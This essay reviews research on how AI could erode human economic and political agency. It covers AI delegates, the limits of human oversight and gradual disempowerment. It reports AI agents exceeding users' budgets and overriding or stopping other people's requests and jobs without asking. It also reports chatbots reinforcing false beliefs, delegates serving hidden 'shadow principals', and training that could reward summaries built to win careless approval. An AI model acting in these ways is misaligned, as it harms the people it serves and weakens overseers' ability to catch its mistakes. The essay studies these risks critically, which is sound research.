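Some experiments suggest that people will sometimes pay more for human work. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, predicts growth in the "relational sector", where the person is part of what the customer is buying. JBizNews' *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason* describes an experiment in which people would pay about twice as much for an item after learning that some others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In a later experiment, AI involvement sharply reduced this premium because people saw AI-made goods as easy to copy. Conlon and Schwardmann's games weren't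 rare in this way, so both findings could be right. Human work might sell at a premium when it is rare but not when it is an everyday purchase.

If buyers paid extra for handmade goods because they were rare, that would help a few potters and painters more than it would help workers in general. If a million people who lost office jobs took up hand-printing towels, the towels would no longer be rare. These people could still sell one another haircuts and piano lessons, but if they had to buy food and electricity from firms run by machines, they would, as a group, need money from those firms' owners or from the state.

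Buyers also have to believe that a person did the work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines online communities where people commission art and pay partly for the artist's labor. An artist can show sketches and unfinished versions, or draw while the customer watches. Ines could film herself printing, but if AI can fake such videos, even honest printers may lose their premium.

Self-published novels show what can happen when buyers don't know whether AI wrote a book. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 novels sold on Amazon and matched the novels with their daily sales (*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, 2026). None of the books carried a disclosure about whether AI had written any of the text.

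| AI-written share of the text | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

Books with no AI text still sell best, but the share of sales going to books with more than 25% AI text rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared books' revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days on sale. Among books with no AI text that sold at least one copy, average revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where average revenue rose by 35%.

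This pattern fits displacement by volume. Genres differ in other ways, so AI may not have caused the whole pattern, and the study doesn't count writers who gave up. Many of the winners are people. Of 385 authors who went on publishing books with a lot of AI text, 287 released more books a month than before. Readers spent $1.7 million on eight such books published under one author's name.

### Living on what the machines earn

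Someone without a wage can still have an income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse under full automation but most people to be much better off, partly because people also earn money from investments. Their company has a stake in automation, but their reasoning holds for anyone who owns enough shares.

Trammell and Patel doubt that most people will keep an economic role as workers and owners. So far, they argue, capital has made workers more valuable. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, but an extra pair of hands is worth more when there are plenty of hammers. This has limited how much owners can gain by accumulating capital. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would remove that limit, and nearly all income would then go to the robots' owners. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in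 2022, 42% held no shares.

The gap could keep widening, because rich investors tend to save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to everyone else. Suppose a saver with $1,000 earns 20% a year and a fund with $1 million earns 25%. The fund starts out 1,000 times as large as her savings, and after 30 years it is about 3,400 times as large. She then has about $237,000 and may live well, unless housing prices have risen as fast as her savings. Trammell and Patel want a steep tax on large fortunes, agreed internationally so that owners can't move their capital to wherever taxes are lowest.

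Thompson replies that if machines can make everything, everyone can have everything, so it hardly matters who owns the machines. That doesn't follow, because the owner of goods that cost almost nothing to make may still not share them. He argues more convincingly that it would be odd for AI to become that powerful and still obey the property laws of 2025. He thinks people would either lose control of it or change their ideas about property.

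Governments could also redistribute the income. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, considers this fairly likely. Voters who tolerate great fortunes while growth depends on them may be less willing to tolerate immortal billionaires who do no work. Redistribution would require voters to keep their power, which is less certain if states no longer need their citizens' labor.

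Ownership may not bring lasting control either. Europe's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and a firm hold on politics, but within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, often peacefully. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and much of the gain went to newcomers. Aristocrats couldn't easily buy a share of every new industry, because many of the best firms funded their growth from their own profits. Some writers on AI expect human owners to lose their dominance in a similar way. Shareholders also know less about a company than its managers do, and that gap would widen if the managers were AI systems working faster than any shareholder could follow.

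Even small losses of ownership compound. If the original owners keep 99% of their share of all capital in each round of growth, they have 37% of their original share left after 100 rounds. If they keep 90% each time, they have 35% left after ten.

But the wealth the aristocrats lost went to other people. Humanity as a whole would lose its wealth only if AI systems came to own property, which the law doesn't now allow, or controlled it so completely that the legal owner no longer mattered. Owners whose AI managers were truly loyal would also be much better off than a duke with a dishonest steward. Critics of the comparison add that many heirs of the nobility are still rich. This is weaker evidence, because the families that kept their money are the ones people notice, and the French royals and the Qing dynasty fared much worse.

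A shrinking share of the economy need not make anyone poorer. If the economy grew 1,000-fold while people's share fell from 100% to 1%, they would have ten times as much as before. A few people go further and say advanced AI systems might deserve to inherit the future, as children do. Opponents answer that people can approve of any outcome if they are willing to adopt the winner's values. The tenfold gain is the stronger argument, at least as far as people's comfort is concerned, but it is an average. The quarter of Americans who own nothing would not benefit unless someone shared the gain with them.

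### Firms that automate too much

Owners could lose from automation too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that lay off one another's customers. Suppose ten firms compete, a worker costs $100 a day, and AI can do the same task for $30. Replacing her saves $70 a day, before the cost of fitting AI into the business. She makes up 30% of her lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the ten firms' products. The firms together lose $35 a day in sales, but the one that replaced her bears only $3.50 of that loss.

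Fitting AI in gets harder with each additional task. Suppose the extra cost rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where s is the $70 saving, ℓ is the $35 in lost sales, N is the number of firms and k is the $100 extra cost of the last task. Their combined profit would be highest if each firm automated only a share (s − ℓ)/k.

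| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Share that would be best for all the firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

Firms that foresee the harm would still automate, because a firm that holds back loses money whatever its rivals do. A voluntary agreement would fail for the same reason. A basic income would support the people laid off but wouldn't change what firms gain by replacing them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. With ten firms, the tax on each task would be $31.50 a day, which is the part of the loss that falls on the other nine.

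The size of the problem depends on how quickly people find new work. If laid-off workers soon earned as much elsewhere, the firms would lose no sales and the right tax would be zero. The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the firms' products. It counts wages and profits but not what customers save when prices fall. Lower prices may be one of the main benefits of automation, so the case for the tax is probably weaker than these figures suggest.

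### Layoffs so far

Companies have begun to blame AI for job cuts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite reports that over 100,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI named as a main cause in more than half of the cases. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. There are early signs that entry-level workers are the worst affected.

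These counts show that some firms are replacing people, but not whether or how much AI has reduced employment. They leave out hiring and what people who lost their jobs earned next. A company that hired too many people may also prefer to attribute its cuts to AI. And 100,000 jobs is a small number compared with the American workforce alone, which is over 150 million. Better evidence would compare jobs and pay in occupations whose work AI can do with those in similar occupations whose work it can't.

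Projections for the next few years are milder than Barnett's long-run fears. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages in cognitive occupations, such as office work, are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have, and people move into those jobs. Neither an accountant nor a plumber would be close to subsistence in this scenario, but it ends in 2030, and Barnett's one in three chance runs to 2045.

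## Loss of agency when an AI acts for a person

Ines could have a delegate, an AI agent that acts for her, to help her deal with all these machines. It could hide scams from her, answer customers overnight, haggle with cotton suppliers and fill in the marketplace's forms. If everyone had an equally good delegate, many of the losses in this argument might never happen. This is the strongest objection to the whole argument, and it challenges premise 5, that AI helpers won't give back what people have lost.

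Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, objects in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI delegates could give ordinary people bargaining power they have never had. He imagines a tireless representative that knows its owner's wishes in detail. If a child has asthma, for example, the parent's delegate could charge diesel trucks for using their street, and each truck's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. Today the parent would have to find the drivers, agree on a price and make them pay, which would cost more than the deal is worth. Delegates could also bargain as a group. Ten thousand people living near a factory rarely manage to organize, but their delegates could agree almost at once on what the factory must pay them to pollute more.

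Obadia (2026), in a research plan for the British agency ARIA, imagines agents as "our faithful representatives". *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents, notes that users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them. A buyer who knowingly lets an agent choose slightly worse cotton to free up her evenings has not lost agency.

A delegate can't do everything for a person, though. If Ines's delegate discusses printing presses with other members' delegates, she still misses the conversations she joined the forum for.

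### What a delegate must do

For buying, selling and guarding, a delegate preserves a person's agency if it meets four conditions:

- It follows her aims.
- She can understand what it does and undo it in time.
- It is about as good as the agents it deals with.
- She can leave it.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) similarly requires that users be able to inspect and override an agent's picture of their preferences, limit sensitive actions, and change providers without losing their personal data.

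A delegate that fails these conditions can do more harm than having no delegate. *Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) lists six ways to attack someone's agency. The examples in this table are invented.

| Attack | How it could happen to Ines |
|---|---|
| Stop her plans from working | A marketplace blocks her delegate |
| Spoil her planning | Her delegate relies on false cotton prices |
| Shape what she wants | It keeps praising one company's ink |
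| Convince her that her aims are out of reach | It tells her that small printers can't compete |
| Keep her from forming true beliefs | It hides messages from unhappy customers |
| Leave her only bad options | Every supplier insists on a year's contract |

Swarup points out that people can lose agency without an attacker. Someone might train as a programmer, for instance, and find that AI has taken the jobs. Tools extend what people can do, so a faulty tool takes some of that ability away. People also need to notice when something is undermining their plans, or they will keep making new plans that fail for the same reason. That is difficult if the cause is the AI acting for them, which should have warned them.

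### Whose aims it follows

Ines's delegate may also serve the company that built it, the platform it runs on or an advertiser. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) calls these other parties "shadow principals". *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company can give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's.

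In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the big platforms' agents to steer users toward the platforms' own products or those of sellers who pay them. They compare such an agent to a matchmaker who goes back and forth between two sides and also takes a cut, unlike a lawyer, who should represent only one side.

Krier expects competition to prevent this, because users will abandon agents that don't serve them. But users first have to notice the problem, and evidence from chatbots suggests they often won't.

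*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They couldn't see what each user valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had an AI model rate the conversations. In a test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

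Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. An AI confirming a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him would count. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative messages written by the AI and regretted it at once.

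These rates suggest that most people use chatbots without losing control of their lives. The true rates may be higher, because users who regret something may never return to tell the AI. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases daily.

User ratings are more worrying for Krier's argument, because users favored some conversations whose harm they couldn't see. In a separate set of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users did mark down harm they could see. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted, or judged right and wrong, against their own values, and in many of those cases the users said they regretted it.

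Some of those users may have liked handing over a decision, and advising someone isn't the same as buying cotton for her. But if a delegate is pleasant enough, Ines may recommend it to her friends even though it misleads her.

### Checking 600 decisions a day

Suppose Ines's delegate makes 600 small decisions a day, such as answering a customer, changing a price or turning down an offer. If she spends 30 seconds on each one, checking will take her five hours a day. She got a delegate to save time, so she probably won't do this for long.

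She could instead check 20 decisions chosen at random, which takes ten minutes. If six of each day's 600 decisions are bad, she has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one on a given day and a 76% chance within a week. So sampling will probably reveal a delegate that keeps making mistakes, but she has only a 3% chance of checking the one decision that commits her to a year of cotton. If she usually takes a week to notice a problem, a right to cancel within 24 hours won't help her much.

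Having people approve an AI agent's actions might achieve little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the experiment swapped one command for a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

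Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was explaining why it had made this check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. But people using the product for real work approve 97% of such requests, and 62% have at some point switched off some or all of them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

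The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. People seem to consider a few large questions much more carefully than many small ones. Ines could decide whether she wants a yearly contract and leave the wording of 600 messages to the delegate.

Her judgment may also get worse the longer she supervises. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are for the rare emergencies it can't handle. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving becomes a habit. People start to trust an answer because it is fluent or cites sources, and they practice the underlying task less, so they become worse at spotting mistakes.

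Mitchell and colleagues also describe how AI training could make this worse. If developers count every approval as a success, they reward the system even when a tired person approves its work carelessly. The system may then learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which encourage more careless approvals.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions, and following a plan while the agent carries it out is much harder. They have good evidence for fatigue, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it. The evidence that people lose skills over months or years of using agents is weaker, since some of it comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. The training loop is so far only a possibility.

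### Matching opponents and leaving

The third condition is that a delegate must be about as good as its opponents. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, stronger models got better prices and people with weaker ones didn't seem to notice. Krier expects such gaps to close as the technology gets cheaper, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But extra spending could improve a delegate more than it improves a phone. A billionaire could pay for his delegate to think longer about each deal, or run a thousand copies of it to search for better deals.

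Kapoor and colleagues suggest that people could tell their delegates to deal only with agents of the same ability. That would require a trustworthy way to certify ability, and it might leave Ines with few suppliers. Even if delegates were equally able, the people they act for would not be equally rich, and Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for too little because he needs the money now.

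Krier disagrees with Kapoor and his co-authors about how hard it will be to switch agents. Krier thinks people will be able to switch with almost no difficulty, so bad agents will quickly lose their users. Kapoor and his co-authors think platforms' agents will be harder to leave than today's websites, because an agent that has learned someone's habits over several years will serve that person much better than a new one can. A right to transfer that knowledge to another provider would help, and they want governments to explore it.

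Doing without a delegate may be harder than switching delegates. If customers' agents buy from whoever replies first, Ines can't go back to answering messages herself at lunch. Her control over the shop then depends on having a good choice of delegates. Needing a delegate doesn't by itself end her agency, since few people could manage a complicated trial without a lawyer either.

### When everyone has a delegate

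Even delegates that follow their owners' aims can leave those owners worse off together. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested this in 77 scenarios where several people wanted more than they could all have. In some runs each person had their own agent, and the agents could message each other. In others a single agent served everyone. Scores for Claude Opus 5, one of the five models they used, show the difference:

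| What people shared | An agent each | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic | 70% | 85% |

The first two rows show how much of the best possible value the group achieved. The third covers cases where the relevant facts arrived over several calls, and shows how often both an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient whose slot was taken got a new one. In a fourth setting, people shared a food order or a booking, and one of them made a special request. The single agent honored it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

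Large groups of agents often did nothing. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents also interfered with one another. In 65% to 77% of the runs with shared orders and bookings, depending on the model, at least one agent overrode a person's special request, for example by removing a dish they had asked for. Some models repeatedly stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without asking, and the runs where this happened usually scored higher.

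Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to make people's wishes clash, so the results don't show how often this would happen in ordinary life. Better instructions also helped a great deal. In the clinic, they raised the separate Opus agents' success rate across all scenarios from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

A single agent also has a drawback that these scores don't measure. Whoever runs it knows what everyone wants and decides who gets what, much as a platform does. People may reasonably accept somewhat worse results to have a representative of their own, especially when they are bargaining against each other.

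Delegates built on the same model can also crowd one another by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test in which agents learned that one option had worked. In all 24 trials, every agent then chose that option, though it could complete only six jobs. If 100 towel printers used the same delegate, it might tell them all to print the same Christmas pattern.

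People who let an AI agent act for them can end up worse off than people who act for themselves. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how people and AI agents chose a road. Of the 240 people, 129 averaged less than an hour per trip, but no agent did. When agents made up a large share of a mixed group, they did worse than the people in it. People's habits varied more, which may have spread them across the roads.

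### Why hiring a lawyer is different

People have long relied on lawyers, brokers and fund managers, and hardly anyone calls this a loss of agency. *Who's in Charge?* likewise doesn't treat deferring to someone or losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS still gets where she wants to go.

Human representatives roughly meet the four conditions. A client tells her lawyer what she wants and decides whether to settle. She may not follow his legal argument, but he asks her a few important questions instead of 600 small ones. She can get a second opinion or fire him, and he generally can't work for her opponent in the same case. An investor may understand even less of what her fund manager does, but she can compare his results with the market's and move her money. When these protections fail, people complain, for example about brokers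 who keep trading a client's shares just to earn commissions.

Doctors are a closer comparison because patients often can't judge the advice they get. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can have and much of what the patient knows about her illness. *Who's in Charge?* notes that medicine responds to the risk this creates with ethical training and principles that protect the patient's choices.

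Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a doctor can't rewrite the terms of the relationship alone, whereas an AI developer designs the assistant, sets the terms and can change both later. The scale also differs, because a bad lawyer harms his own clients, while one bad update could change millions of delegates overnight. Ines also has no benchmark like a market index for checking whether another delegate would have found cheaper cotton. Independent tests that gave every delegate the same shopping task would partly fill that gap.

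### Duties, public delegates, limits and pauses

One remedy is to make developers fiduciaries, whom the law would require to put their users' interests first, as it requires of trustees. According to Lange's *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), no such duty currently covers conversational AI. The paper argues that developers of assistants that people use for months should owe them loyalty, care, good faith and candor, because these assistants invite users to rely on them and users can't check what the developer is doing. For instance, a developer that tuned an assistant to keep people chatting would have a conflict of interest and would have to remove the conflict, neutralize it or stop.

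A company can break Lange's duties without harming anyone, so Ines wouldn't have to prove she had lost money. She or a regulator would still have to discover the breach. Companies also answer to shareholders, who may prefer an assistant that keeps people chatting. There is little evidence yet of how well such duties would work for AI.

Another remedy is a delegate that no platform controls. Kapoor and colleagues want publicly funded models and computing power, and rules that stop platforms from blocking users' own agents. A delegate running on Ines's computer could keep her data private, but in 2025 Kapoor and colleagues thought that powerful agents would need more computing power than most people have at home. They also admit that nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal to its user, so running the delegate on her own computer wouldn't guarantee its loyalty. Krier suggests giving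 people on low incomes vouchers for delegates, or providing publicly paid delegates that work like public defenders. A state-run delegate might be a poor choice for someone in a dispute with the state.

Spending limits are simpler. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much an agent does without asking can be a design choice, separate from how capable it is. Ines could let her agent spend up to $50 a day and require it to ask before spending more. She would have far fewer decisions to review, and at worst she would lose $350 in a week. But a written instruction may not be enough, since some agents in the simulated haggling over cars and homes exceeded their users' budgets. A limit set by her bank would be safer because the agent couldn't ignore it.

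Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep supervisors alert, such as regular breaks, shifts, planted errors and practice without AI. Many of these suit a company better than they suit Ines, who has nobody to share shifts with at her towel shop. She could still choose a supplier herself before seeing the delegate's choice, or place every tenth order by hand. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder, so a company that added such steps might lose customers.

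The best direct evidence is for deliberate pauses. In the shared orders and bookings, the other agents nearly always received the special request, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a block that stopped an agent from checking out until it had read its messages. Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of reruns with the block and 46% without it. Sonnet 5 did so in 62% with the block and 30% without it. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

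That pause lasted only as long as an agent needs to read a message. Ines would need much longer, and she can wait without losing out only if her rivals have to wait too, so the whole marketplace would need a rule requiring a longer pause.

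## Whether the losses would spread and become permanent

A marketplace could introduce such a pause next month, and people could undo most of Ines's other losses too. Her shop can reopen, and the forum's moderator can find time to read her application. Premise 6 is that losses like these get harder to reverse over time, because each one leads to others and weakens the people who would have to reverse it. The claim that AI could push people out for good depends on this premise.

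### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for such a spiral. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but more because people are useful to them. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because someone needs their work. In the United States, pay for labor has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century.

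States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to the population they come from. Culture has also had a limit, because ideas that ruined a community tended to die out with it. If AI can do the work, generate the tax revenue, guard the government and spread the ideas, then economies, states and cultures depend less on people and these limits weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

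Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. It could save $3 billion by closing schools, but a less educated workforce would eventually earn 10% less, which would reduce tax revenue by $8 billion. Now suppose AI companies pay $95 billion and workers only $5 billion. Closing the schools would still save $3 billion but would reduce revenue by only $500 million. Voters could still object, but the finance ministry would no longer have a financial reason to keep the schools open.

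Governments of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxing their citizens, can similarly act more independently of those citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor, since several Gulf states pay for generous public services. Timing also seems to matter, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

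Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Position* that governments should start taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, a company that charged $1 for using its model would owe the government 10 cents. The money could support people who lose their jobs, but a state that relied on it could, like an oil state, have less incentive to look after its citizens.

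Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of problem as shifting the burden. A loss in one area weakens resistance in the others. If the state replaces lost wages, people who used to fund it now depend on it. If they ask it to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they may see and say. Companies can also use their profits to influence lawmakers and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

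The same links could also work in people's favor. Voters can protect wages, and people with wages can pay for campaigns and newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues say only that the links don't favor human interests by themselves, so the spiral isn't inevitable. Whether it happens depends on how much influence people still have when the pressure starts.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". They use "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

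| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People may be richer, but AI systems make most of the decisions | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a small niche | AI-driven culture becomes incomprehensible or harmful to people |
| State | People still vote, but their votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat |

Their example of relative disempowerment in culture is many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and a wider audience but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

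David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin that the early years would probably look very good for the average person, with better services and cheaper goods. He expects the danger to come later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy runs short and people have to compete with machines for it. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," but by then the machines would no longer need people.

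Neither kind of disempowerment has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way left to restore their influence. For example, a country could hand thousands of decisions to AI and still be able to take them back.

### Two other ways to lose control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an economy could slip out of human control as companies compete to keep up. In its scenario, AI starts by writing emails, then runs projects, departments and whole supply chains. Managers who check its work lose to rivals who don't. Eventually people lack the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would be as damaging as switching off the power grid.

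In another scenario, told as a short story, AI never gets better than human experts. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, fires nearly all the architects and lets clients design buildings with a chatbot. The buildings are moldy and badly planned, but so cheap that developers still make money. Investors cover Vastum's losses, and a housing shortage leaves tenants with little choice. Other industries also replace their experts with AI, until too few remain to correct its errors. Finally, an AI warning system mistakes balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

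| Scenario | What drives it | How good the AI is | Where people end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Better than people at almost everything | With little influence, and perhaps without basic necessities |
| Autonomous economy | Fear of falling behind rivals | Too fast and complex for managers to follow | Dependent on systems they can't run or switch off |
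| Mediocre AI | Hype, greed and contempt for experts | Worse than the experts it replaces | In a badly run society that ends in disaster |

The story's writer thinks the losses are very unlikely to spread and become permanent, partly because the public already distrusts technology companies. Bad products also leave room for better ones. If Ines's rival sold towels with smudged patterns, many of his customers would come back to her. The story avoids this outcome only by giving Vastum patient investors and tenants who can't move. But an industry that stops training experts, as one does in the story, may be unable to go back even if the AI turns out to be disappointing.

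### What attack and defense would add

In these scenarios, people lose their places mainly because machines are cheaper or faster, or because someone believes they are. An institution that values its staff can resist that pressure by paying more to keep them, but keeping people who have become a security problem is harder.

Suppose a bank lets its phone staff make exceptions for customers who have lost their documents. Fraudsters with cloned voices start asking for the same exceptions. The bank can forbid its staff to make them, or it can replace the staff with software that never does. Either way, no one at the bank can still help an honest customer who has lost her documents. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of discretion among officials helps keep a state responsive to human needs.

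*Gradual Disempowerment* also mentions that governments might come to see human decisions as a "security risk". *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response, finds that view reasonable if the AI is trustworthy, and compares human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big choices. The comparison suits missile defense better than a benefits office, where applicants often know things about their own lives that no system has recorded.

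Attackers also make it dangerous to be the first to stop using automated defenses. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters are spread evenly over ten marketplaces, 100 to each. If nine marketplaces install automated defenses that make fraud unprofitable, all 1,000 may move to the tenth. A marketplace that later brought back human moderators might attract them all too. A firm that refuses to automate would then face the attackers its rivals had driven away, in addition to the higher costs it would have in ordinary competition.

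Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country would endanger itself by removing AI from its military. Banks, marketplaces and forums could get stuck in the same way, though this is an inference from their argument, not one of their findings. The inference is weakened by the fact that marketplaces in one country can share information about fraudsters, and a law can require them all to keep human appeals. Rival armies have no government above them to impose such a rule.

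Attacks can also overwhelm the institutions that are supposed to correct other losses. If Ines sues over her frozen payouts, the court must handle her case alongside a growing number of AI-assisted filings. Overwhelming these institutions is probably the most direct way the arms race could make premise 6 true.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People appear in them as onlookers, although people have often fought back against disruptive machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals,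 who may organize better than earlier machine-breakers did.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect AI's development. In that case, a widely believed warning about disempowerment could help prevent the disempowerment.

But the historical examples don't show that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power. Duvenaud thinks unrest could speed up the loss of freedom. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and could block roads every day, a government might restrict protest to survive. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, since it wouldn't need them to get to work. Jedlička's critique makes it seem less likely that people would lose power without resisting,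 but it leaves open whether their resistance would succeed.

He also doubts that every country would follow the same path, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. If even one large region kept people in charge, others could copy it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a region would fall behind, so that the strongest economies would be those where people have the least influence. That worry is serious if keeping people involved costs a lot, but a country that gave up only 1% of its output to do so could probably stay competitive for a long time.

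### How much time people would have

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while remaining tools, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, which would give existing institutions time to adapt.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. Recent progress, such as the break-ins into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, is better evidence, at least about what AI can do. But their forecast depends more on how quickly institutions such as hospitals and courts start to use AI, which can be much slower than the growth in its abilities.

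Attackers, though, can use AI without going through a procurement process or getting a regulator's approval. Within a few months, the volunteers who maintain curl went from receiving too many useless reports to receiving too many good ones. AI could therefore be a normal technology in most offices and still force forums, banks and software projects to change their rules quickly.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow losses leave time to respond, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. Governments can still impose rules that large platforms dislike, as Australia did when it barred children under 16 from social media. Courts could also make a marketplace repay Ines for a mistaken freeze.

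Duvenaud expects voters to have less success with automation itself. He thinks politicians may promise to protect jobs, but competition with other countries will leave them without workable ways to do it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more a restriction costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. Both points apply mainly to expensive measures such as banning AI from whole industries. A right to have a person review a blocked account would cost far less, so rivals would gain less by refusing it.

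People don't have complete control today either. A majority of citizens in a democracy can't simply order a company to shut down a data center, because the law protects the company too. The losses should therefore be measured against the limited influence people have now.

Voters may have a fairly long time to act. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. During that time, even the winners will employ people, and governments will still tax their wages.

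### Whether everyone would lose power

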